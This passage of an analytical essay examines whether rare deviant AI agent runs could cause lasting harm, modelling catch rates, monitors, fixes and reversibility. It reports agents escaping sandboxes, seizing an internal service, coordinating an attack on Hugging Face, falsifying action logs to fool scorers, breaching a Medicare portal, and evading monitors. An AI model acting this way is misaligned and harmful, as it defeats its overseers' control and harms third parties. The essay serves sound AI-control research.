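Supporters of the slogan emphasize that the safeguards had already failed. The backdoor was in official releases and on its way to a very large number of computers when Freund found it while investigating slow performance. He might have missed a backdoor that caused no noticeable delay. Nobody can use this case to estimate how often backdoors are caught, because people know only about the ones that somebody has found.

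Sceptics can point out that Jia Tan needed more than two years, a stable identity and a plan that carried over from one piece of work to the next. A rare deviant run has none of these, and a second, unrelated one could not supply them.

However, the comparison depends on where the run takes place. Much of Jia Tan's effort went into gaining permission to publish changes. An outside agent faces the same barrier. In the AI Security Institute's July runs, for example, a human maintainer refused malicious code from an agent. An agent working inside a company may be able to propose changes to important code immediately, because the company has already decided to trust the model. Its changes would still have to pass review, whereas Jia Tan had become one of the people who decided what went into a release.

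## Limits on what a single run can do

An agent run usually lasts hours or days, whereas Jia Tan had more than two years to plant the XZ backdoor and could correct mistakes along the way. A natural reply to the argument is therefore that a single run can do too little for its deviation to matter much.

A catastrophe would take far more skilled work than one run can supply, so the run would first have to gain some lasting access that let the work continue. It would have to do this before its process ended, with whatever permissions its task happened to give it, and without making a mistake that exposed it. These limits reinforce one another, because a run that is short of time has fewer chances to get around a restriction, and every restriction adds steps to the plan. If the limits are tight enough, premises 3 and 4 almost never both hold, and the number of deviant runs hardly matters.

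### How much work lasting reach takes

The reply is right that one run cannot do the work a catastrophe would require. But gaining a first foothold can take far less work, as Shlegeris argued about unmonitored copies.

OpenAI gives an example in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack. On 26 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack, an agent in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator access to an internal service that supplied research agents with software packages. Another agent used that access to create a persistent user account. Agents kept control of the service until 5 July, when OpenAI took it offline and revoked their login details.

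A few runs were therefore enough to gain a foothold that lasted nine days, but the agents did nothing close to catastrophic with it. They used it to run commands and share information while they worked on their evaluation tasks, and their heavy use eventually crashed the service.

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report made a similar distinction for an older model, Claude Opus 4. Evidence about the model's abilities gave strong reassurance about harm that would require it to work very reliably for a long time while evading detection, but less about harm from one-off actions. Gaining a first foothold may take only a few actions, so the evidence is less reassuring about that risk.

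### What a run has permission to touch

A run in a customer's chat may only be able to return text, while a coding agent inside an AI company may be able to change the programs that train the next model. Anthropic therefore based its April 2026 assessment on a model with "powerful affordances within an organization", meaning one whose position lets it do a great deal. The most capable models are often in such positions. Axios reports that Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and its unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

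Differences in permissions can concentrate the risk in a small share of runs. Suppose a model has 100 million runs, of which 100,000 take place inside its developer with broad permissions. Each privileged run has a 1 in a million chance of a lasting success, and each ordinary run has a 1 in 100 billion chance. On average, the privileged runs then produce 0.1 lasting successes and the rest produce about 0.001, so the privileged runs account for about 99 per cent of the risk despite being only one in a thousand of all runs.

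In this example, the reply is correct about almost every run, and applying the privileged rate to all 100 million would overstate the danger a thousandfold. But the chance of at least one lasting success is still about 10 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the 100,000 privileged runs. A developer would therefore reduce the risk more by restricting those runs than by making customers' chats safer.

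Anthropic's own incidents show a similar concentration. Its fuller assessment of the cases in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, bringing the total to seven runs. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar or greater severity. Six of the seven runs came from the roughly 141,000 in its July review, which make up 0.03 per cent of the transcripts. All seven had internet access by mistake and lacked the safeguards against cyber misuse used on released models.

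However, the search's first stage looked for signs of internet access, and only the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged received a closer review. The search could therefore have missed a run that did something serious entirely within Anthropic's own systems, and the runs with the broadest internal permissions are best placed to do that.

The assessment also revises Anthropic's July view that the incidents were closer to operational failures. The company now finds that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from intermediate points, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model's behaviour did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous, so the run now looks more like a deviant run than an honest mistake.

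Each of the seven runs worked alone, so a single run can do real damage when it has the right access. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of them, and no attempt to coordinate with other agents or evade oversight. The runs are good evidence of what a single run can access, but they give little reason to think a run would use that access to prepare something lasting.

Permissions limit a run only as well as the surrounding software enforces them. The agents that took over OpenAI's internal service started with shared login details meant for fetching software packages. Developers also make mistakes about permissions. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 report includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A count of privileged runs based on the permissions developers intended to grant would therefore be too low.

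### How long a run lasts

A run that ends after an hour cannot carry out a plan that takes a month. This limit is weakening as runs get longer. Anthropic's seven runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which is long enough for many attempts at a difficult step.

METR measures a related quantity, a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, GPT-5 had a horizon of about three and a half hours, though METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. In METR's May 2026 update, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so they cannot establish how far the newest models exceed that level.

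A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the model runs. A model may finish a day of human work in much less than a day, or keep going for days without finishing. The horizon also doesn't show how long a model could work against people who were trying to stop it. It is set at a 50 per cent success rate. Failing half the time is little protection if one success is enough, but the chance of success falls quickly when a plan needs several such tasks in a row.

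Ending a run may not stop everything it started. An agent can start sub-agents, which do part of its work as separate runs and continue after an operator stops the first agent unless the software stops them too. This could happen without any plan to outlast the first run. thezvi relays AI safety researcher Nate Soares's point that an AI could bring about a misaligned state by starting sub-agents carelessly, even if it wasn't misaligned itself. Operators can reduce this problem by ending all of a task's processes together, if they know which processes belong to it.

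### How many steps have to go right

If a plan has k steps and a run completes each with an independent probability s, the run completes the whole plan with probability s^k. This probability depends strongly on both s and k.

| Steps in the plan | 80% reliable per step | 95% reliable per step | 99% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 8% | 61% |

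If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success, a 50-step plan would probably fail even over thousands of attempts, while a three-step plan would work about half the time. The calculation is therefore a good reason to doubt that one run could carry out a catastrophe from start to finish, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could gain a foothold.

A run that completes each step with 80 per cent reliability has an 11 per cent chance of finishing a ten-step plan, which is high when many runs make the attempt. Ten independent attempts would give a 68 per cent chance of at least one success. The protection that unreliability provides can also disappear quickly as models improve. Raising per-step reliability from 80 to 99 per cent makes a run about eight times as likely to complete ten steps, and more than 40,000 times as likely to complete 50.

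In the table, one failure ends the plan, but a run can often try again. When one way of registering an account failed, for example, Mythos 5 found another. Suppose each try at a step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, fails without exposing the run 15 per cent of the time and exposes it 5 per cent of the time. A run that can keep trying until it succeeds or is exposed completes the step with probability 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05), or about 94 per cent. It completes ten such steps about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent without retries. Failures protect defenders when they expose the run, so a model that makes many mistakes may still be dangerous if few of them expose it.

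In Claim 4.5 of its August 2026 report, Anthropic applies this kind of reasoning to undiscovered, severe context-dependent misalignment. A model would have to get a whole series of things right to cause catastrophic harm through one of the report's eight pathways, and Anthropic judges that current models are not capable enough to do so. This reasoning is closer to a rule of thumb than a calculation. Many of the report's conclusions also depend on a separate claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to undermine oversight deliberately). The models generally did poorly on tests of their ability to hide their reasoning and actions.

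thezvi thinks both the claim about covert capabilities and the broader claim that 4.5 supports are probably true for now, but finds the evidence thin. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and conceal them, and Anthropic itself acknowledges that it could be wrong about them. He also describes the arguments for the broader claim as mostly an appeal to the company's experience.

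Claim 4.5 is most convincing when a single run must complete every step from deviation to catastrophe. It is less reassuring about a run that completes only the first few steps and leaves the rest to a copy of the model or a more capable later model. The claim is also about what current models can do, so Anthropic has to reassess it for each new model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

These limits apply to a run working alone, but in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, runs worked together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, which two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee spent six days examining at OpenAI. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the material and warn that they may have missed some of the agents' mistakes.

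OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a piece of practice software using one specified flaw. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into that way, which the designers did not intend. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation. Some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another through the internal service that supplied their software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the evaluation would score their work.

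According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a connected group of computers and downloaded four private code repositories. No single run did all of this. One agent found working login details and a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data, and a different agent later ran programs on those servers.

METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents persuaded runs with little budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin those runs' own tasks but give the group information. A lone run cannot make that trade, because it would lose everything by ruining its own task.

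Pooling also helps runs complete a series of hard steps, so the unreliability of each run may offer little protection. Suppose a run has a 5 per cent chance of completing each step. A lone run would complete ten such steps about once in 10 trillion tries. If 100 runs try each step independently and share any success, at least one completes a given step 99.4 per cent of the time, and the group completes all ten about 94 per cent of the time. This assumes that failed attempts don't alert anyone and that the runs don't all share the same blind spot.

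The group also partly escaped the limit on run length. The agent that started the main board passed its research to a newer agent with the same task, which became the leading coordinator. Some agents left automatic tools that sent information to the board after their runs had ended. However, many runs, including every central coordinator that METR identified, ended at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply because of this and a lack of useful results. Hundreds of runs could replace one another for a while, but the effort still depended on enough of them being active at once.

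In the period METR studied, all that work never produced the general method of cheating the agents wanted. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce correct answers for their tasks, but they didn't rely on these because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not included any such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat it. A group with this much computing power can do serious damage and still be bad at pursuing its own aim.

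The attack is also relevant to covert capabilities. METR found false records of the agents' actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Those it found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the automated scorer, and the agents did not seem interested in altering their written reasoning, though METR could not rule out subtler cases. The findings concern OpenAI's models, so they do not refute Anthropic's claim about its own, but they weaken any general assumption that current agents cannot tamper with evidence of their actions.

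The attack is a poor example of a rare deviant run. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. A test that recreated that situation with just ten independent runs would almost certainly have revealed the behaviour. About 95 per cent of the agents involved used one internal research model, which OpenAI says had been trained while an earlier message board was in use. The runs shared a flaw and a situation that triggered it, unlike a one-in-a-million run that goes wrong for reasons specific to that run.

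If the agent that started the main message board had behaved perfectly, another agent would probably have started one. Agents in the same evaluation had already set up another board about five hours earlier, and OpenAI traces similar boards in training back to May. The case is therefore a weak example of a single run that needed to succeed only once.

One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot". The warning is mainly about large groups of runs with a common flaw, but it also applies to rare deviant runs. METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. If that inclination is common, a run that deviates for some rare reason may be able to recruit others that would never have started an attack themselves. The deviant run's own limits would then matter less than how readily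 the others followed. Because this readiness would be common, developers could test for it by placing a model among agents that are already misbehaving, without waiting for a rare run to start an attack.

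## Whether repeated attempts help the defenders

The agents that attacked Hugging Face benefited from there being many of them because they shared what they found. When runs share nothing, more attempts may instead work against them, because every failed attempt gives somebody a chance to notice, and a developer that catches one run can change the conditions for all the others.

In computer security, the counterpart to the defender's dilemma is the intruder's dilemma, which Bejtlich (2009) named in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*. A defender needs to detect only one sign of an intruder to start responding. An intruder leaves several kinds of sign on even one computer and more on each additional one, so a larger break-in is more likely to attract attention. Bejtlich noted that this holds only if defenders can see what happens on the computers. Security teams often can't, because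 other departments own them.

An AI developer has two advantages over a company facing human hackers. It controls the computers that its internal runs use, and it can learn something about all runs of a model by catching one, because they share the same weights, whereas catching one hacker reveals little about the next. The developer can then stop, restrict or retrain all the runs together. A catch is less informative when misalignment depends on context, since the trigger for one deviant run may be unrelated to the trigger for another.

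### The traces that one run leaves

The benchmark *AGENTS4D* gives some idea of how many signs an unsafe run leaves. Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) turned 76 ordinary workplace tasks into 328 test cases by planting harmful instructions where an agent would come across them, for instance in a file, a web page or its stored memory. They ran each case once on each of 20 combinations of a model and the software around it. In 4,461 of the 6,560 runs (68 per cent), the agent did something they had defined beforehand as unsafe.

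They then sorted the evidence from the unsafe runs into seven stages of work, from reading the input to delivering the result. They found evidence at two or more stages in 97.7 per cent of these runs, and at three or more in 86.7 per cent. The most common number of stages was four. Checking only the finished work would have been a poor way to find the unsafe runs, because 97 per cent of them also completed the assigned task.

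A weak monitor can be useful if a deviant run leaves evidence at several stages. A monitor with an independent 30 per cent chance of spotting the evidence at each stage would catch 51 per cent of runs that leave it at two stages and 76 per cent of those that leave it at four.

Covert runs may well leave fewer traces than these did. The agents in the benchmark were following instructions that someone else had planted, and the set-up gave them no reason to hide. An agent trying to stay hidden could choose steps that leave few traces, or falsify its records. The 97.7 per cent figure also covers only runs that Zhou and colleagues had already identified as unsafe from their records, so a run that left no usable evidence could not lower it. The researchers knew which signs to look for in each case, whereas a monitor in real use has to recognise deviations nobody has described. They also assigned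 evidence to stages using automatic rules they had not checked against blinded human judgement, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### A race between the first success and the first catch

Consider a series of attempts at a step with lasting effects. Each attempt succeeds unseen with chance s, defenders catch it with chance c, and otherwise it fails without anyone noticing. If the first catch ends the series, the chance that a success comes before it is

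s + (1 − s − c)s + (1 − s − c)²s + … = s/(s + c)

The first term is the probability of success at the first attempt, the second is the probability of success after one unnoticed failure, and so on. The sum includes infinitely many terms, so its total is an upper limit on the probability of success for any number of attempts.

With s at 1 per cent and c at 50 per cent, the chance of at least one success is about 2 per cent. If nobody reacted to failed attempts, the chance over a hundred attempts would be 63 per cent. The formula for total risk over millions of runs assumes that runs continue after failed attempts, so in this example it overstates the danger about thirtyfold.

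The result depends only on the ratio of c to s. If both fall to a tenth of their former values, the chance that success comes first is still 2 per cent, because attempts that fail undetected only delay the outcome. A more capable model is dangerous when it raises s relative to c. If s is 10 per cent and c is 20 per cent, success comes first a third of the time.

Catching an attempt ends the series only if it leads to an effective fix. If only one catch in ten does, c in the formula shrinks to 5 per cent and the chance of success rises to about 17 per cent. Delay also raises the chance of success, since many runs go on at once. If the first catch leads to a fix but ten more attempts take place before the fix is ready, the chance that at least one attempt in the series succeeds is about 11 per cent instead of 2.

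There is also more than one series of attempts. If each of 20 generations of models starts afresh with a 2 per cent chance of a successful deviant run, the chance of at least one success is about a third. At 17 per cent each, it is 97 per cent. The chance for later generations could be lower, because better monitors and stronger barriers carry over to the next model, or higher, because the next model will probably be better at evading them. Unrelated triggers inside a single model add up in the same way if a fix for one does nothing about the rest. Five of them at 2 per cent each would give a 9 per cent chance of at least one success.

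### Whether a model that attacks once would attack again

All of this assumes that there would be more than one attempt. In its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic claims that a model that attacked at all would probably attack more than once, unless the attack altered the model's weights or instructions so that later runs held back. From this and its belief that monitors catch most kinds of attack, the company concludes that reviewing transcripts afterwards would probably reveal serious misconduct on most of its risk pathways. It counts this review as a significant defence only against threats it can recover from.

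Anthropic supports the claim in a footnote. Let a model have n good opportunities, and let it attack at each one with an independent probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is

np(1 − p)^(n−1)

which is highest when p = 1/n. At that value it equals (1 − 1/n)^(n−1). Even a model whose attack rate was ideal for attacking exactly once would therefore attack never or at least twice with probability

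1 − (1 − 1/n)^(n−1)

For three opportunities this is 56 per cent, and as n grows it approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. (The formula printed in the footnote omits the "1 −" at the start and would approach 37 per cent. Anthropic states the limit correctly, so the slip does not affect its argument.)

The footnote is a good answer to the worry that a model might plan to attack exactly once, because the plan would usually fail unless the model's runs could coordinate. But "never or at least twice" combines two very different outcomes. With many opportunities, the 63 per cent consists of a 37 per cent chance of no attack and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. The remaining 37 per cent is the chance of a single attack. If there is any attack, the chance of a second is therefore 26 out of 63, or about 42 per cent. At this rate, a model that attacks is more likely than not to do so only once,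 which is the opposite of what Anthropic wants to show.

For other rates, let λ be the average number of attempts, np. When opportunities are many and each attack is unlikely, the chance of a second attempt given a first is

1 − λ/(e^λ − 1)

Suppose the number of deviant runs follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. If at least one deviant run occurs, the chance that there is more than one is 5 per cent when λ is 0.1 and 42 per cent when λ is 1. It exceeds 50 per cent only when λ is above about 1.26. Nobody chooses λ when the deviation is unplanned, so it could easily be lower than 1.26.

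Anthropic's claim has a better defence than the one in its footnote. Nobody knows λ in advance, and a first attempt is evidence that it is high. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that λ is 0.1 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 10. A first attempt is far more likely in the second case, so once one has occurred, the chance of a second attempt is about 56 per cent. The claim is therefore most plausible for flaws that many runs share, and least plausible for a run that deviated because of some accident in its own text, which is the kind of case that does most to make the slogan persuasive.

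Anthropic's August 2026 report gives a four-step argument that applies only to reversible threats: the AI would make repeated attempts, many of them would happen where monitors operate, the monitors would catch at least one, and the company would then deal with the cause. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold 41 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, all four would hold 81 per cent of the time.

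### The dilemma for the slogan

The dependence on λ is awkward for Anthropic, but also for the slogan. If attempts are so common that one is bound to succeed eventually, failed attempts should usually come first and give warning, and if attempts are too rare to give warning, a success is also unlikely.

The table uses the same values as before, 1 per cent for s and 50 per cent for c, and treats attempts as independent. The last column is s/(s + c) multiplied by the chance that anything decisive happens, 1 − e^(−λ(s + c)).

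| Average number of attempts (λ) | Chance of a second attempt, given a first | Chance of a success if nobody reacts | Chance of a success before the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 42% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 2% |

The defenders' ability to learn from failed attempts makes almost no difference when attempts are rare, but the risk is small then anyway. If attempts are common, learning keeps the risk near 2 per cent. Anyone who argues that an enormous number of runs makes success nearly certain must therefore explain why the defenders would learn nothing from the earlier failures.

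The dilemma limits only the likelihood of a success, and a chance of one in a thousand per model may still be too high if the result would be catastrophic and permanent. The low figures also come largely from the assumed value of s. If half of all attempts succeeded unseen and defenders caught the other half, the chance of success would be about 5 per cent at a λ of 0.1 and 50 per cent at a λ of 10. At those odds, a rare attempt is a serious risk, and a success often comes before any failure.

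### Attempts that wait for a good opportunity

The relevant values of s and c are those at the time a model makes an attempt. If it acts only when the odds are good, averages over all its runs are misleading. Redwood Research doubts that misaligned runs meet good opportunities only by coincidence, and adds that catching and blocking early attempts might not rule out a later success.

In Anthropic's own experiment with a cautious Mythos Preview, about 35 per cent of the model's attempts at one task went unnoticed, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If defenders caught the other 65 per cent and the first catch ended the series, the model would succeed before being caught 35 per cent of the time. Defenders would have far fewer failures to learn from than with a reckless model.

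How long a run can wait depends on its goals. Redwood Research points out that an AI whose unauthorised goals concern only its current task or its own run cannot wait for a later run to act, and may therefore accept a higher risk of getting caught. The failed attempts that defenders see may come mainly from such runs. A run with a long-term aim can leave the attempt to a later run in a better position, if it expects later runs to share that aim. Defenders who caught many impatient runs would then still know little about whether any patient ones exist.

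Clustering can also help defenders if they know where to look. Anthropic says that tests of hacking ability are unusually likely to bring out the behaviour seen in its real-world incidents, because they reward persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles. Developers run these tests many thousands of times, so they are an obvious place for close monitoring. But developers also deliberately reduce the safeguards against cyber misuse during these tests, so attempts there meet weaker barriers than they would elsewhere.

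### Failures that nobody notices

A failed attempt helps the defenders only if someone sees it and understands it. In Anthropic's system for reviewing internal use, an automated monitor must first flag the transcript, and a second stage must then pass it on to researchers. Anthropic tested the stages separately. A recent version of the monitor that reads both a model's inputs and its outputs flagged five of seven real transcripts that involved recklessness or a security risk. The second stage discards about 95 per cent of what the monitor flags. When Anthropic planted five transcripts from a staged exercise in a day's traffic, four reached the researchers.

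Multiplying the two results gives a catch rate of about 57 per cent for transcripts that the monitor sees, close to the 50 per cent assumed above. The results come from only seven and five transcripts, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. The monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage did not pass the flags on, probably because it concentrates on the main risk pathways.

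The monitor caught almost nothing when tested against a METR tester's best evasion strategy. If c is zero, s/(s + c) is 100 per cent, so a run that keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually. Anthropic does not expect Mythos Preview to find and use such a strategy reliably without help. The monitor still raised a flag in 14 of 15 tests with attacks written by models, which were given varying amounts of detail about the strategy. The catch rate therefore ranges from very high for a careless or ill-informed run to almost zero for one that knows the monitor's weaknesses.

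If defenders catch no attempts, it is hard to tell whether there were few or whether they missed them. If a model made ten attempts on average and defenders had a 50 per cent chance of catching each one, they would have less than a 1 per cent chance of catching none. If the chance per attempt were only 1 per cent, they would catch none 90 per cent of the time. A developer that has seen no attempts needs good evidence, from staged attacks, that it would have seen them before it can conclude that there were few.

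### Whether fixes hold

OpenAI's record in 2026 is the most detailed test so far of whether catching one run leads to a fix that stops the next. According to OpenAI, agents in training runs that began in May and June were already getting around limits on internet access and on communication with one another. Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* reports that, by the company's account, this activity went undetected for a time. On 5 July OpenAI regained control of the internal service that some agents had controlled, but the attack on Hugging Face began six days later. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The timeline in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* shows that OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity only on 19 July.

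Hugging Face's investigators later recovered about 17,600 actions by the attackers. By Bejtlich's reasoning, such a large operation should have been easy to notice, but the defenders lacked the visibility his reasoning requires. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every run with tools.

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. The failed attempts improved the defences, as the intruder's dilemma predicts.

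The response to the Hugging Face attack was much larger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly and redesigned its network controls so that a single breach would not open a way to the internet. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model, which took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were to pause the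 activity.

On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the internet and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the run (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises a fuller account from a lawsuit that California filed in November, whose allegations no court has tested. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but no automatic mechanism stopped the run, and it continued for another two hours before people intervened.

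If that account is right, detection time had fallen from days to minutes since July, but the response still took longer than the August plan seems to allow. Detecting a high share of deviant runs helps less when a run can continue after it is detected. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

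OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company promised to resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. The company evidently does not expect any one fix to make further pauses unnecessary.

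The second pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI then repaired. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort.

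Outside confirmation is still incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several further vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

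On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which an agent had written scripts a few weeks earlier to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI as saying it believes, but is not certain, that the behaviour might stem from training meant to help models resist prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in material a model reads). If so, training against one kind of failure contributed to another. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a further attempt by an internal model to reach the internet. The article appeared on 6 November, but the attempt is evidence about the October fixes only if it happened after them.

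An earlier fix may have helped even if a new incident follows it. The models had become more capable, and wider monitoring finds incidents that would previously have been missed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Detecting one attack had led to the discovery of many other incidents, much as Bejtlich would predict, but those incidents had escaped notice when they happened.

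A few failed fixes need not be disastrous. Suppose the chance of success (s) is 1 per cent and the chance of a catch (c) is 50 per cent. If the fixes made after the first two catches failed and the third fix worked, the chance of a success before the third catch would be about 6 per cent. The danger is greater if a fix removes only the attempts that monitors can see. Training a model until its monitor stops raising flags might leave s at 1 per cent and cut c to 2 per cent, and a success would then come before the next catch a third of the time.

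OpenAI could test its repairs because its agents often tried to escape. But a developer that catches a one-in-a-million deviation and retrains the model would need about three million clean runs in similar conditions to show, by the rule of three, that the rate had fallen. The developer may not even investigate the deviation thoroughly. Anthropic says it is less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident, and it has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations find effective remedies. Stronger containment is easier to test because it should stop a run regardless of why the run deviated, and developers can have agents attack it as often as they like.

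## Whether an isolated success can be undone

Containment that passes every test can still fail in use. Whether serious harm follows depends on the argument's fifth premise, because a lasting effect leads to such harm only if nobody finds and undoes the effect first.

### Durable and irreversible effects

An effect that outlasts its run is durable, but it is irreversible only if nobody can restore the earlier situation, even after learning exactly what happened. A planted file is durable but reversible, because someone can delete it. If a run copies model weights to outside computers, the developer may never be able to recover them, because it can't tell how many copies exist or delete files on a stranger's computer.

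A run can leave behind something that lasts but can still be shut off, and it can do irreversible harm without leaving anything that keeps acting. An agent created an account on OpenAI's internal package service that outlasted the run, but OpenAI was able to cut off the agents' access. A run that posts a private document on a public website may leave nothing that keeps acting. Even if the owner takes the page down within minutes, anyone who read it still knows what it said.

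An effect can also become irreversible over time. Poisoned training data is easy to delete before training begins. Once a model has learned from it, the developer has to deal with the model as well as the data, and doing both doesn't reverse any damage the model has already done. Anthropic's term "reversible threat" therefore covers only effects that defenders can undo if they find them before the harm occurs.

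### The condition for repair

Counting from the moment the run takes its lasting step, a repair comes in time if

time to detect + time to trace + time to remove < time to serious harm

Tracing means finding out what the run changed and where the effects spread. Being able to delete anything within a minute is of little use to a company that takes two months to learn there is something to delete.

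In 2026, about twelve weeks passed between an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website and the company's report of it to the government. OpenAI had given the agent an internal test that involved researching public spending on medicine. When a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused some of its requests, the agent broke in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the breach to 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and notified the Australian government on 10 September.

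The notice went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw it almost 36 hours later, according to documents summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, after repairs had begun.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's discovery | 54 |
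| From the discovery to the notice | 30 |
| From the notice to confirmation of the weakness | 5 |

For 84 of those 89 days, the only organisation that could repair the portal didn't know about the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI said it spent the month before its notice "validating and investigating the facts". The government's own systems had missed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation would examine why.

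The incident caused little harm. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI said in its notice that the agent had created a small test file on the server, but that a review had found no sign of continuing access or of access to patient records. The outcome was mild because of what the agent did, as the repair was too slow to have done much to limit more serious harm.

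Suppose another run left something harmful on a similar server. Let the harm be equally likely to begin on any day, after an average wait of H days, and let discovery work the same way, with an average wait of D days. If notice and repair take another R days, the chance of repair before harm is

H/(H + D) × e^(−R/H)

The fraction is the chance that discovery comes before the harm, and the exponential is the chance that the harm then takes at least R more days. With the Medicare delays, D is 54 and R is 35. The chance of a timely repair is 79 per cent if harm takes a year on average, but only 11 per cent if it takes a month. Cutting R to one day would raise the 11 per cent to 35 per cent, and also cutting D to five days would raise it to 83 per cent. One breach can't establish typical delays, but the example shows how much a developer could gain just by telling the owner sooner.

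### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

Some settings can tolerate a few failures that nobody repairs. In the post *low stakes alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain it. The AI may behave badly for a while when it encounters something new, but retraining corrects it before anything irreversibly bad happens. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions, or even one, can matter a great deal.

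Christiano also gives a formal version. A model makes T decisions in sequence. The largest difference in value that any one decision can make, assuming the model is aligned from then on, is ρ. The number of decisions that pass before the developer can train the model on what it has just done is k. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, within a constant multiple of

ρk√T

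Under this limit, making four times as many decisions only doubles the allowed loss, so the average loss per decision halves. Christiano argues that training on a good enough objective could plausibly meet the limit, though he has no proof for neural networks. The limit is meaningful only if ρk, the total damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

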